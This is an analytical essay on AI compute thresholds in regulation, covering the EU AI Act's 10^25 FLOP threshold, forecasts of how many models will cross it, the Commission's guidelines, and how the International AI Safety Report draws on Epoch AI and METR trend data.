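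A year later, California adopted SB 53, also Wiener's bill. The threshold of 10^26 operations had been designed to be just out of reach, but it now applied to a model already in use, because Grok-3 had passed it in February 2025. SB 53 reserves its heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. That protects small companies better than a compute threshold can, because the price of 10^26 operations keeps falling.

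An order Trump signed on June 2, 2026 asks companies to give the federal government up to 30 days of access to new frontier models before releasing them more widely, according to Scientific American's *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*. Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order* describes this as a preference for voluntary collaboration over regulation.

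### Should compute be the trigger at all?

The reasons for using compute are largely practical. A regulator needs to know which models to examine before anyone has tested them, and developers plan large training runs carefully enough to know the compute in advance. A cloud provider can also verify the figure without seeing how the model works, according to *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation* (Heim and Koessler, 2024). Compute costs money, so a high threshold leaves out universities and small firms. It is also difficult to cheat, because with the same algorithms, cutting compute makes the model worse, whereas a developer might be able to lower a benchmark score without making its model much less capable.

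Compute is only indirectly related to danger. More of it lowers a model's prediction error, lower error usually brings more capability, and more capability usually brings more risk. Heim and Koessler accept that each of these relationships is imperfect and call compute "a very crude proxy" for risk. They therefore want regulators to use it only as a first filter, to decide which models warrant notification and testing. They think the test results should then mostly determine what a developer must do to reduce the risk. They compare this to how the US Environmental Protection Agency checks whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds some level before carrying out a full risk assessment.

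Hooker, who led the research arm of the AI company Cohere, considers compute thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Better data, better training methods and extra computation when answering can all make a model more capable without more training compute. One of her examples is Meta's Llama 3 8B, which easily outperforms Falcon 180B, an older model with more than 20 times as many parameters. The comparison somewhat overstates her point, because the gap in training compute is smaller than the gap in parameters. Meta trained its model on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion. By the usual formula, Llama 3 8B took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP and Falcon 180B about 4 × 10^24, so the better model still used only about a fifth of the compute.

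This is good evidence that a fixed threshold loses its meaning over time, but weaker evidence against using compute to find the most advanced models in any given year. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* points out that the leading language models have consistently been the ones trained with the most compute, regardless of what smaller models can do a year later. Hooker's own proposal partly allows for this. It would replace the fixed number with one that adjusts automatically to the models released each year, and combine compute with other measures in a risk index.

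Her objection about prediction is harder to answer. Researchers can't reliably predict the scale at which a dangerous capability will appear, so they can't say whether 10^25 or 10^26 is the right threshold. Some harms, such as toxic text and leaks of private training data, also increase with model size even in models far below either threshold. Heim and Koessler agree that the right level is very uncertain, and they would leave many such harms to rules that don't depend on compute.

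Much of the disagreement therefore depends on what a developer must do once its model crosses the threshold. If the developer only has to file a report, wrongly including a harmless model does little harm. Heim and Koessler argue that, other things being equal, stricter requirements call for a higher threshold. By that standard, the EU's threshold should have been higher than the US's, because the EU imposed heavier duties, but it was lower. Heim and Koessler still judged both rules to be mostly consistent with their advice, because both used compute mainly to trigger further scrutiny.

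Heim and Koessler also disagreed with the EU about which compute to count. The AI Act's recitals include compute spent on fine-tuning and on generating synthetic data, whereas Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run. They wrote in 2024 that fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as that run. Developers now put far more compute into reinforcement learning after the main run, so this advice is outdated, and the EU's broader definition looks like the better choice.

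Google wanted regulators to test what models can do, and compared such tests to crash tests for cars. It conceded in the same paper that AI had no commonly established tests, and this lack was a large part of the case for using compute in 2023. Google would have faced the new duties itself, and it proposed leaving the details to voluntary codes. The industry later moved closer to Heim and Koessler's position. In its *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, which Google helped found, accepts compute thresholds as "at best" an initial filter.

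### Was 10^25 too high or too low?

Philipp Hacker, a law professor, thought the 10^25 threshold was too high. In *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results* (Hacker 2023), written two days after the deal, he asked the Commission to lower it to 10^24, which would have covered GPT-3.5, Claude and Bard. He cited The Future Society's memo for the number of models above 10^25 and for the claim that compliance would cost only about 1% as much as development. Epoch's database was therefore part of the evidence behind his argument, although he didn't mention it.

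Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, expected the EU's threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP) to catch more companies than regulators had in mind. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, he estimated the cost of a training run that size on Nvidia's H100 chip, which performs about 2 × 10^15 low-precision operations a second. At 40% utilization, the run takes about 3.5 million chip-hours, or $6.9 million at $2 an hour. He added half as much again for bugs and failed runs, which brought the total to about $10 million. He thought very few companies had probably spent the equivalent for 10^26 FLOP, about $100 million, on a single run. But many had spent more than $10 million, and he guessed that France's Mistral was one of them.

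Other estimates of the cost vary enormously.

| Estimate | What it covers | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heim and Koessler | Renting chips for the final run | $7 million | $70 million |
| Clark | Renting chips, plus 50% for problems | $10.4 million | $104 million |
| Anderljung and colleagues | Compute alone | No estimate | Nearly $100 million or more |
| European Commission, citing Epoch | Training the model | Tens of millions of euros | No estimate |
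| The Future Society | Buying the hardware, plus energy and a year of staff | €234 million | €1,993 million |

The Future Society's figures are so high mainly because it counted the full price of chips that a company could reuse for its next model. It did this because it thought frontier developers often had to buy their own chips. But the choice also makes compliance look cheap relative to the total. The memo's estimated compliance cost at 10^25 FLOP is nearly €1 million, which is 0.42% of its total but would be close to a tenth of Clark's $10.4 million.

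Clark's prediction has held up well. In December 2023, Hacker knew of at most four models above the EU's threshold. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably cross it in the coming months and that the Commission hadn't committed to changing it.

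## How are forecasts used to keep a compute threshold up to date?

A fixed compute threshold captures more models each year because developers keep using more compute. If training compute grows 4.4-fold a year, the time it takes to grow tenfold is

12 × ln 10 / ln 4.4 ≈ 18.6 months

Suppose a government sets its threshold at the size of the largest training run in the world. About 19 months later, the largest run is ten times the threshold, and after just over three years it is a hundred times. By then, companies well behind the leaders can also afford training runs above the threshold.

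The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP has already fallen relative to the largest training runs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in March 2023, with 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so the threshold was then about half the size of the largest known run. Epoch's estimate for xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, is 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, which made the threshold about 2% of the largest known run.

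GPT-4 and Grok-3 give a rough test of the trend. Starting from GPT-4, growth of 4.4-fold a year puts the first run of 10^26 FLOP in about April 2024. The first one in Epoch's data is Grok-3, ten months later. Some of that error could come from the estimate of GPT-4's compute, since halving it would delay the predicted date by nearly six months. But the trend also implies a largest run of about 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP by February 2025, and Grok-3 used more than that. Growth from GPT-4 to Grok-3 was about fivefold a year.

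The trend predicted the size of the largest training run quite well after two years, but it was poor at predicting when a run would cross a particular threshold, because the size of the largest runs grows in jumps. By Epoch's estimates, GPT-4o, the largest model of 2024, took less compute to train than Google's Gemini Ultra had in 2023.

### How many models will cross?

A regulator that has to examine every model above a threshold cares more about the number of models than the size of the largest. Two forecasts of this number from spring 2025 differ, mostly because they use different thresholds and dates. One is 103–306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. The other, from Epoch, is about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030.

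The first forecast starts from the world's supply of AI compute. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) averaged two estimates of how fast this supply grows, 3.4-fold and 6.3-fold a year. They gave the lower estimate three times as much weight, a choice they admit is subjective, and got 4.1-fold a year. They then assumed that 40% of the compute would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.

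Kumar and Manning then divided the training compute among models of different sizes. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest used about 90% of training compute, and models in the next factor of ten used about 9%. Kumar and Manning assumed that this pattern would roughly continue and that the largest run would use 5% to 50% of each year's total. Their simulation fills each size class with models until the compute for that class runs out. They ran it 1,000 times to get a range of results.

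Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) describes a method that starts from the largest training run. Epoch projected the size of that run from spending on hardware, the price-performance of chips and the length of training. It then assumed that other models would be spread out below the largest one much as they had been since 2010, and that the number of notable models with compute estimates would keep growing by 18% a year. These assumptions could result in the models together needing more chips or electricity than the world has, so Epoch checked for this afterwards. The models in the first version would have needed too much power in 2030, so Epoch cut the cost of the largest computing cluster in its median scenario from roughly $300 billion to $200 billion.

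The forecasts are much closer when they cover the same threshold and date.

| By the end of | Above 10^25, Kumar and Manning | Above 10^26, Kumar and Manning | Above 10^26, Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 10 |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | About 30 |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 80 |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | No figure given |
| 2029 | No forecast | No forecast | 235 |

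The ranges are 90% intervals, and Epoch's figures are for its median scenario. The two forecasts of the number of models above 10^26 are close at first, but by the end of 2027 Kumar and Manning expect 47 and Epoch expects 80. This is probably because Kumar and Manning expect training's share of compute to fall that year, while Epoch expects the largest run to grow 4.6-fold a year until 2030. Epoch's other scenarios are much further apart than the two medians. Epoch expects about 10 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 if investment stalls, and about 80 if it booms.

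Agreement between the two forecasts is weak evidence that either is right, because both teams extrapolated from Epoch's database of notable models. The teams also knew each other's work. Kumar and Manning thank Epoch's Josh You for his comments, along with Lennart Heim, who was then co-writing a study of the EU threshold for the Commission's Joint Research Centre. Epoch AI thanks that study's lead author, Alexander Erben, and an official at the UK's science department for his "support and input throughout the project". An official's involvement in a forecast before publication is rarely documented this well, but the acknowledgement doesn't show what the department did with the result.

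The shared database also makes both forecasts too low. It leaves out models that developers never announced and models that meet none of Epoch's criteria for notability, and the forecasters could use only the listed models that had a compute estimate. In May 2025, Epoch knew of at least 324 models that had probably used more than 10^23 FLOP. Only 156 of them were notable, and only 84 of those had specific compute estimates, so a forecast based on those 84 would be too low by a factor of nearly four.

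The undercount is much smaller near the frontier, because very large models are almost always notable. But a fixed threshold falls further behind the frontier as training runs grow. If the largest run grew 4.6-fold a year from Grok-3, it would be a thousand times the 10^26 threshold by about August 2028. Epoch's figure of 235 models for 2030 could therefore be several times too low, at the time when a regulator would most need to know how many models it had to deal with.

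Kumar and Manning tested their model on 2020–2023, and its 90% intervals contained every observed count. They overstate this result when they call it considerable evidence for their forecast, because they had built the model from 2017–2023 data and so were mostly testing it on years they had already used.

Kumar and Manning's forecast is hard to test on later years because compute figures for many leading models are missing. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that it couldn't rule out. This is consistent with the forecast of 32–64 for the end of the year, but only nine of the 33 had estimates that Epoch called high-precision, and eight had no figure. Epoch included OpenAI's o1, for example, because OpenAI had enough hardware and had probably built it on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o.

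EU law could cover fewer or more models than either team forecast. Some developers, particularly in China, may never offer their models in the EU. But a company that heavily modifies someone else's model can become responsible for it as a new model, and neither team counted such models.

### A threshold relative to the largest run

One way to stop the number of models captured by a threshold from growing is to define the threshold relative to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning forecast that a threshold at a tenth of the largest run would capture a median of 14 to 16 new models each year from 2025 to 2028. The 90% intervals are wide, from 6 or 7 models up to 35. For a threshold at about a third of the largest run, the median is 6 to 8.

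A single company's release, xAI's Grok-3, would have raised such a threshold about ninefold. The largest known training run before then was Gemini Ultra, at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which would have put the threshold at 5 × 10^24, half the EU's. Grok-3 would have raised it to 4.6 × 10^25, and the rules would no longer have covered most of the models on Epoch's list.

In their study for the Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues also warn that developers might not know which rules would apply to a model they were planning, and that a leading developer could announce or conceal the size of a run to influence the threshold. They suggest that regulators could instead follow the growth trend of the largest runs, so that any single run would matter less. Regulators would still need estimates like Epoch's to measure the trend, unless they had their own data.

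### The Joint Research Centre's study

The Joint Research Centre, working closely with the EU AI Office, ran a pool of 15 outside experts between September 2024 and June 2025. The experts studied how to decide which models count as general-purpose and which pose systemic risk. In October 2025, the Centre announced the release of the pool's six studies. Erben and colleagues wrote the one on compute.

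One proposal is to use compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and to raise the threshold to 10^26 FLOP. Its proponents argue that a threshold of 10^25 would capture too many models, including older ones that probably don't pose systemic risks. A regulator with limited staff would then spend its time on the wrong models. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

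The two recommendations don't fit together very well. In April 2025, about 30 publicly available models were above 10^25 and only two were above 10^26, so the first threshold captured too many for the study's purpose and the second far too few. On Epoch's list from mid-2025, a threshold of 3 × 10^25 would have captured 12 of the models with compute estimates, and 20 models in total if all eight without estimates were also above it. By the forecasts in the table, 10^26 would capture 10 to 20 models for part of 2026 and too many after that. A threshold of 10^26 would have been reasonable for a rule taking effect about a year later, but only if somebody then kept raising it.

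Erben and colleagues expect further changes. They say that regulators who want a threshold to last six months should allow for training compute to roughly double in that time. They also want regulators to publish projected ranges for future thresholds so that developers can plan. In their summary, they recommend reviewing the threshold twice a year, but in the main text they favor continuous assessment by a permanent body of experts, which could respond to a breakthrough without waiting for the next review.

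As algorithms improve, developers need less compute to reach the same capability, which is a reason to lower the threshold. Regulators also have reason to raise it as society adapts to a capability, or when there are more models than they can assess. Erben and colleagues say that to choose between lowering and raising it, policymakers must decide whether the threshold is for seeing what is coming next from the most advanced developers or for covering every model that reaches some level of capability.

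Their own forecast of the number of models was too uncertain to be of much use. Using Epoch's data, they projected how many models would exceed 10^25 FLOP in August 2025, January 2026 and August 2026. Across these dates, their ranges ran from 25 to 2,007 models, and the lower figure was already below Epoch's count of about 30 in April 2025. Yet in the text they warn only of "aggressive projections" of hundreds of models by 2026. That warning supports a higher threshold, but an official who read the text without the chart could easily miss how uncertain the forecast was.

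They give more prominence to their doubts about compute itself. Like Hooker, they write that capability now depends less on the compute used in the main training run. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on post-training, which follows that run. The authors say they probably wouldn't have expected this a year earlier. They think compute thresholds would stop working altogether if developers could keep making an existing model much more capable with little extra compute. They saw no sign of this in 2025 and still considered compute the best measure available before a model exists.

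The Commission's science service published the study, but the study includes the Commission's usual statement that the contents don't necessarily reflect its position. The editors add that readers shouldn't take the recommendations as the Commission's view or the editors' own, and the four authors don't all necessarily agree with every claim. An adviser would therefore be wrong to cite the study as the Commission's plan to move to 10^26.

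### What the Commission adopted

The European Commission had received the experts' input when it explained in July 2025 how it would apply the Act. Its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) acknowledge the expert pool by name and leave the systemic-risk threshold at 10^25. Guidelines can't change a number in the Act, but the Commission can do so through a delegated act, which doesn't require a new law.

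| Question | Erben and colleagues | The Commission's guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Systemic-risk threshold | Raise it to 10^26 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP, which the Commission may change |
| When to review it | Twice a year or continuously | No schedule |
| Compute used to generate synthetic data | Generally leave it out | Include it unless the data are public |
| A model made by merging others | Count only the largest of them | Include the compute behind all the combined weights |
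| How to estimate compute | Report both hardware and architecture estimates | Use any method accurate to within 30% |
| First notification | Once the developer has committed its hardware | Within two weeks of knowing that the model will cross |

Differences in how compute is counted can be as large as the difference between the thresholds. Erben and colleagues give the example of a developer that combines ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into one. The result counts as 10^25 FLOP by their method, but would apparently count as 10^26 by the Commission's. The Commission also counts the compute used to generate synthetic data that the developer throws away, so a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 has to include the compute for all 100. A forecast that counts only the main training run will therefore miss some models that cross the legal threshold.

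The experts' influence on the guidelines is hard to identify. The Commission uses the same two estimation methods as Epoch, but both are standard, and it cites a 2020 paper on scaling laws for the formula based on parameters and tokens. The error margin is more likely to reflect the experts' influence, because Erben and colleagues suggested allowing one. The 30% margin is far narrower than the factor of three in Epoch's most confident category, which is reasonable because a developer knows how many chips it used.

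The guidelines also set a compute threshold for deciding which models count as general-purpose at all. The Commission published its calculations for this threshold in an annex, which it did not do for the 10^25 threshold. It estimated the training compute of eight unnamed models with roughly a billion parameters, got results from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, and chose 10^23. Its consultation draft three months earlier had used 10^22, partly because the examples then included models from academic groups and research nonprofits. The Commission decided that these weren't representative and removed them, which helped raise the threshold tenfold.

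When explaining the 10^23 figure, the Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities. The Act allows exceptions to the systemic-risk threshold. It defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, and the Commission says this level will rise over time. A developer whose model is over the threshold but well behind the most advanced models can therefore argue that the stricter rules shouldn't apply. In assessing that argument, the Commission will consider how far the model exceeds the 10^25 threshold, as well as its actual or predicted benchmark scores.

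In effect, this lets the Commission adjust the rules case by case without changing the threshold, but it takes a lot of work. The developer has to provide the evidence and comply with the rules until the Commission accepts its argument, and it can't argue that its safety measures have removed the risk. The Commission has to assess each case and give reasons for its decision. If Kumar and Manning are right that about 30 more models will cross the threshold in 2026, most of them from developers behind the frontier, a higher threshold would save both sides much of this work.

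### The argument over raising the EU threshold

In a paper dated January 20, 2025, before the duties began, the French government urged the Commission to update the threshold and the related criteria by August 2. Bertuzzi and Comte (2025) obtained the paper and reported on it in *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges*. The request was part of France's contribution to a package for simplifying EU rules, and the paper also called for more support for European AI start-ups.

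*EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that by July Germany had joined France in pushing for a higher threshold, and that both governments wanted to reduce the burden on local companies. Mistral, France's best-known developer, had an interest in the outcome because Epoch's list includes two of its models, at an estimated 1.1 × 10^25 and 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and a threshold of 10^26 would exclude both.

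Yoshua Bengio, a deep-learning pioneer who often warns of extreme risks from AI, also supported revising the threshold and giving companies a way to contest their classification. His support, like that of Erben and colleagues, suggests that a higher threshold needn't mean weaker regulation, because a regulator with fewer models to examine can examine each more closely. Industry's preference is less clear. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents several leading developers, had accepted compute only as an initial filter, a position compatible with either threshold.

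The best argument against raising the threshold is that algorithms have improved. Epoch AI cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 each year. Over the three years since the EU chose 10^25 FLOP, that compounds to a factor of about 6 to 150. A model trained today with just under 10^26 FLOP would therefore be much more capable than GPT-4, the kind of model the negotiators had wanted to capture, yet regulators using a threshold of 10^26 would presume it safe enough to skip the stricter rules. To keep capturing models as capable as GPT-4, the threshold would have to fall below 2 × 10^24 FLOP.

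The Act's definition is a reason to raise the threshold, because it compares each model with the most advanced ones instead of setting a fixed level. The Commission can also individually designate a dangerous model that falls below the threshold. But officials have to notice the model first, and its developer has no duty to notify them. Raising the threshold makes more sense if the Commission also has a reliable way to find such models.

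The Commission planned to brief national governments on a threshold update on September 18, 2025, at the European AI Board, where governments coordinate on the Act. It lists no Board meeting that September, and the next one took place on October 24. The Commission also preferred to keep the threshold separate from its wider simplification of digital rules, which went ahead and postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update but that the Commission still hadn't committed to one.

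Enforcement began on August 2, 2026, as Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported, and included the duties for the most advanced models. The Commission can now fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. As of December 2026, the threshold appears to remain at 10^25 FLOP. The Commission's guidelines give that figure, and its undated list of frequently asked questions names the threshold among the parts of the Act it can amend but mentions no plan to do so. The list appears to date from before February 2026, so neither document would necessarily reflect a later decision.

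If the Commission revises the threshold, it will have better evidence than the forecasters had. Since August 2025, developers whose models cross the threshold have had to send the Commission an estimate of their training compute, to two significant figures. The Commission keeps such information confidential, so Epoch and other outside groups can't use it to correct their own counts.

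## What does the International AI Safety Report take from forecasting groups?

Few governments have the Commission's access to developers' own figures. For most of the others, the closest thing to an agreed account of AI progress is the International AI Safety Report, in which a large group of experts assesses the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI. Most of its trend data and many of its projections come from Epoch AI and METR. Readers could easily miss this, because the report usually introduces their findings with phrases such as "one study" and names the organizations only in the numbered references.

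### How the report is made

Governments asked for the report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs, at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. The first edition came out in January 2025, shortly before a summit in Paris. A shorter "Key Update" in October 2025 covered reasoning systems, which work through a problem in steps before answering. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), followed in February 2026, just before a summit in India. It focused on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and dropped topics such as bias and copyright. It also added forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs panels of experts and superforecasters, and scenarios from the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries that provides economic data and advice.

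The UK government commissioned the report, and its AI Security Institute provides the secretariat, according to the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report. But a writing team of more than 30 people has full discretion over the content. The writers send early drafts to outside specialists, and then a combined draft to senior advisers, companies, civil society groups and a panel nominated by governments. The panel has one member each from 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU, according to Bengio and colleagues. The United States, where most frontier AI is developed, is not among the 29. Panel members give only technical feedback, and the writers adopt what they think appropriate, so the report can include a growth rate that a nominee objected to or a government disagrees with.

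The report's second edition covers evidence published before December 2025. It marks a reference with an asterisk if a for-profit AI company published it or if more than half of its authors work for one. It doesn't mark work that hasn't been peer reviewed, so a citation of a page on Epoch's website looks the same in the text as a citation of an article in *Nature*.

Forecasting groups also helped write and check the report. Epoch's Anson Ho belongs to the writing group. Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project were among the informal reviewers. Two of the four core writers come from intermediaries. Nestor Maslej is the first-named author of Stanford's 2025 AI Index, and Philip Fox works at the KIRA Center. Their influence on the text is well documented, but these roles don't show who proposed which figure.

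### Counting the references

The second edition has 1,451 references, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary by the British think tank BISI. They are numbered in the order they first appear, and the first 281 are in Chapter 1, which covers capabilities. Of these, 24 are by Epoch or its staff, seven are by METR and one is by the Forecasting Research Institute. None of the next 170, which are in the sections on AI-generated content and manipulation and the start of the discussion of cyberattacks, are by these groups.

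Chapter 1 relies on the three groups most in its section on capabilities by 2030, where they account for 24 of the 89 new references (27%). Epoch supplied three of the chapter's five data charts, and METR supplied one. Counting references understates METR's role, because the chapter cites its 2025 paper on task length ten times.

| Claim in Chapter 1 | Group | What the main text keeps |
|---|---|---|
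| Training compute of the largest models grows about fivefold a year | Epoch AI | The condition that the trend continues, but no range |
| The compute needed for the same performance falls two- to sixfold a year | Epoch AI | The range |
| Training datasets grow 2.5-fold a year | Epoch AI | An average, without a range |
| Compute can keep growing at this rate until about 2030 | Epoch AI | The condition that investment continues |
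| The length of software tasks AI agents can finish doubles about every seven months | METR | The success rate and type of task, but no confidence interval |
| AI tools slowed experienced programmers by 19% on complex tasks | METR | The type of programmer and task |
| AI has a 50% chance of scoring 55% on a hard mathematics test by 2027 | Forecasting Research Institute | The probability and date |

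Of the 24 references to Epoch's work, 19 are pages on its website and two are conference papers. The reference list also includes an earlier preprint of one of the papers, which is about whether developers will run out of text to train on.

### What happened to the compute figures

The report's main passage on compute growth stays close to Epoch's figures but leaves out their uncertainty. Bengio and colleagues write that the training compute of the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year, and that if this continued until 2030, developers could train models with roughly 3,000 times more compute than today. They cite two Epoch pages, one of which has "4-5x per year" in its title. Epoch's more recent 90% interval is four- to sixfold a year.

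The figure of 3,000 evidently comes from fivefold annual growth over five years, which gives 3,125. Keeping Epoch's interval of fourfold to sixfold growth would have given a range of roughly 1,000 to 8,000 times (1,024 to 7,776).

A box of key information at the start of the same section gives a very different number: the compute used to train the largest models could grow 125-fold by 2030. That equals three years of fivefold growth, so the projection may start from a later year, but neither passage gives a starting date. Over five years, it would be only about 2.6-fold growth a year. A technical supplement at the end of the section gives another figure, a 10,000-fold increase over GPT-4 by 2030 if existing growth rates continue.

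Each of these projections implies a size for the largest training run in 2030. Starting from Grok 4, which used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the box implies about 6 × 10^28 FLOP and the main text about 1.5 × 10^30. Starting from GPT-4, the supplement implies about 2 × 10^29. The highest figure is 24 times the lowest, and an official could accurately quote any of them.

The International AI Safety Report handles the conditions for continued growth in compute better than it handles the numbers. It describes this growth as technically feasible, meaning that chips and energy probably wouldn't prevent it, and says it is unknown whether companies will keep investing enough. A frontier training run already cost about $500 million in computing, and the report cites projections of $1–10 billion for the next generation. It forecasts that growth in compute will slow substantially if AI doesn't earn enough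 to justify such sums.

The International AI Safety Report keeps the range of estimates for algorithmic efficiency but seems to misapply it. It reports that studies suggest a threefold improvement each year but can't rule out anything from twofold to sixfold. It then says that at the upper bound, developers could reach the same capabilities with 10–100 times less compute by 2030. But sixfold annual improvement would cut the compute needed by a factor of nearly 1,300 after four years and nearly 7,800 after five. A reduction of 10–100 times is closer to what the lower half of the range would give, which is 16-fold after four years at twofold improvement and 81-fold at threefold. The report uses the figure to argue that rules must cope with rapid change, but a regulator who relied on it would greatly underestimate how fast a fixed compute threshold could become outdated.

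### Task length in the summary and the main text

A list of key developments near the front of the International AI Safety Report includes the claim that AI agents "can now reliably complete" some tasks that take a programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. The figure comes from METR's time horizons, and "reliably" here means an 80% success rate. Few employers would consider a programmer with that rate reliable, but it is a more cautious threshold than the 50% used for METR's better-known figure, which would have given more than two hours.

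The main text is much more careful. Bengio and colleagues explain that the tests use well-specified software tasks and leave out common difficulties such as incomplete information, and that an 80% success rate probably isn't good enough for many professional uses. They also report that agents that succeed half the time on 2.5-hour tasks succeed less than a quarter of the time on four-hour ones. However, they omit METR's wide confidence interval.

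| Subject | Summary pages | Main text |
|---|---|---|
| Task length | Agents "reliably" finish some half-hour programming tasks | They succeed about 80% of the time on well-specified ones |
| Compute by 2030 | Could grow 125-fold | Would grow roughly 3,000-fold on the current trend |
| Algorithmic efficiency | Projected to improve two- to sixfold a year | Has improved two- to sixfold a year; experts disagree about whether this can last |
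| Progress to 2030 | Could slow or plateau, continue, or accelerate | Four OECD scenarios, without probabilities |

The first row compares the main text with the list of key developments, the next two with the box, and the last with the executive summary. The executive summary is less informative but much harder to misquote, because it contains no growth rate for compute and no doubling time, only the judgment that current trends are "consistent with continued improvement".

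The seven-month doubling time was also going out of date. METR's 2026 revision put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, although this was for the 50% success rate. Starting from half-hour tasks, agents would reach eight-hour tasks after four doublings, which would take 28 months at the Safety Report's rate and just under 12 months at the faster one. The revision was published after the report's cutoff, so it couldn't be included, but officials were still reading the old rate months later.

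### Forecasts and scenarios to 2030

The second edition of the International AI Safety Report contains few probabilities. One set comes from a pilot study by METR on whether AI could advance as much in two years as it did from 2018 to 2024. AI forecasting experts gave this a median probability of 20%. Superforecasters gave it 8%, rising to 18% in scenarios where AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. The report includes both groups' medians and identifies the study as a pilot.

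The event forecast in the pilot study is a threefold speed-up. In its November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, METR put the speed-up in the company's combined test score at about 1.9-fold. The two measures use different baselines and the second covers a single company, so they are only loosely comparable, but the superforecasters' 8% forecast now looks low.

For the wider range of possibilities, Bengio and colleagues use four scenarios from the OECD's *Exploring Possible AI Trajectories through 2030*.

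| Scenario | AI in 2030 | How it happens | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Quickly does tasks that take people hours, but makes errors and needs much supervision | Larger training runs stop helping, or investment falls, and no breakthrough follows | Speed of passenger aircraft after 1960 |
| Progress slows | A useful assistant that can work on a computer but has trouble learning new skills | Existing methods bring smaller gains, and investors see lower returns | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s |
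| Progress continues | Does many professional computer tasks that take people a month | Compute and data keep growing, and developers overcome some current limitations | Moore's law |
| Progress accelerates | Matches or surpasses people at cognitive work | Major breakthroughs, with AI contributing more and more to its own development | DNA sequencing, 2000–2020 |

The OECD considers all four scenarios plausible, and the Safety Report gives no probabilities for them. A ministry can use them to test whether its policy would still make sense in each case, but without probabilities they are much less useful for deciding how much to spend on preparing for the fourth.

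The scenarios also draw on the trend data. The Safety Report cites METR, Epoch or both for the first three. It cites Epoch's study of whether AI scaling can continue through 2030 for both the second scenario, where bottlenecks slow progress, and the third, where they don't do so before 2030. Citing it for both is reasonable because the study examines the bottlenecks themselves. For the fourth scenario, the report cites two industry publications on AI's contribution to AI development, both marked with asterisks.

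METR's trend can be compared directly with the OECD's third scenario, in which progress continues and AI can do a month's work. If agents could do half-hour tasks in November 2025 and the length doubled every seven months, they would reach about 70 hours (nine working days) in January 2030 and 210 hours (more than a month of work) in December. The main text describes the same trend as leading to tasks of "several days" by 2030. Both descriptions fit the trend, the main text's at the start of 2030 and the OECD's near the end, but they would give a labor ministry quite different impressions.

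### Does the report depend on too few sources?

One could object that the section on 2030 depends on a few small organizations whose staff know each other and, in Epoch's case, helped write the report. Its only cited sources on the growth of compute, algorithmic efficiency and training data are by Epoch's researchers and their co-authors. Nothing in the section would reveal a systematic error in Epoch's database, and reviewers couldn't easily check the figures beyond confirming that they were quoted correctly.

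Bengio and colleagues partly answer this in their discussion of evidence gaps. They say that scientific evidence relevant to forecasting is limited and that the public knows little about how developers build the most advanced models. This leaves little else to cite. The groups' work doesn't all suggest rapid progress. METR found that the length of tasks AI can complete is growing rapidly, but it also found that AI slowed experienced programmers down, and in another of its studies an agent's working code still needed considerable human effort before anyone could use it. The references include an Epoch article titled "The Case for Multi-Decade AI Timelines".

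Sayash Kapoor, a prominent skeptic, also belonged to the writing group, and Arvind Narayanan was a senior adviser. The report cites their essay "AI as Normal Technology" for the view that organizations and regulators take years to adapt, however fast the technology improves. This disagreement is mostly about how quickly people will adopt AI, and it doesn't provide a second measurement of how quickly compute or task lengths are growing. That would require data from the developers or from another group willing to collect it from scratch.

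Because sources are scarce, the International AI Safety Report has good reason to rely on Epoch and METR. It also has reason to keep their error ranges and name both groups in the text, since readers have no other estimates to compare with theirs.

### What governments do with it

In forewords to the International AI Safety Report, the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, calls it "an essential tool for policymakers", and India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, writes that it should help policymakers and others shape national strategies. Both ministers had reasons to praise it, because the UK had commissioned the report and India was about to showcase it at its summit.

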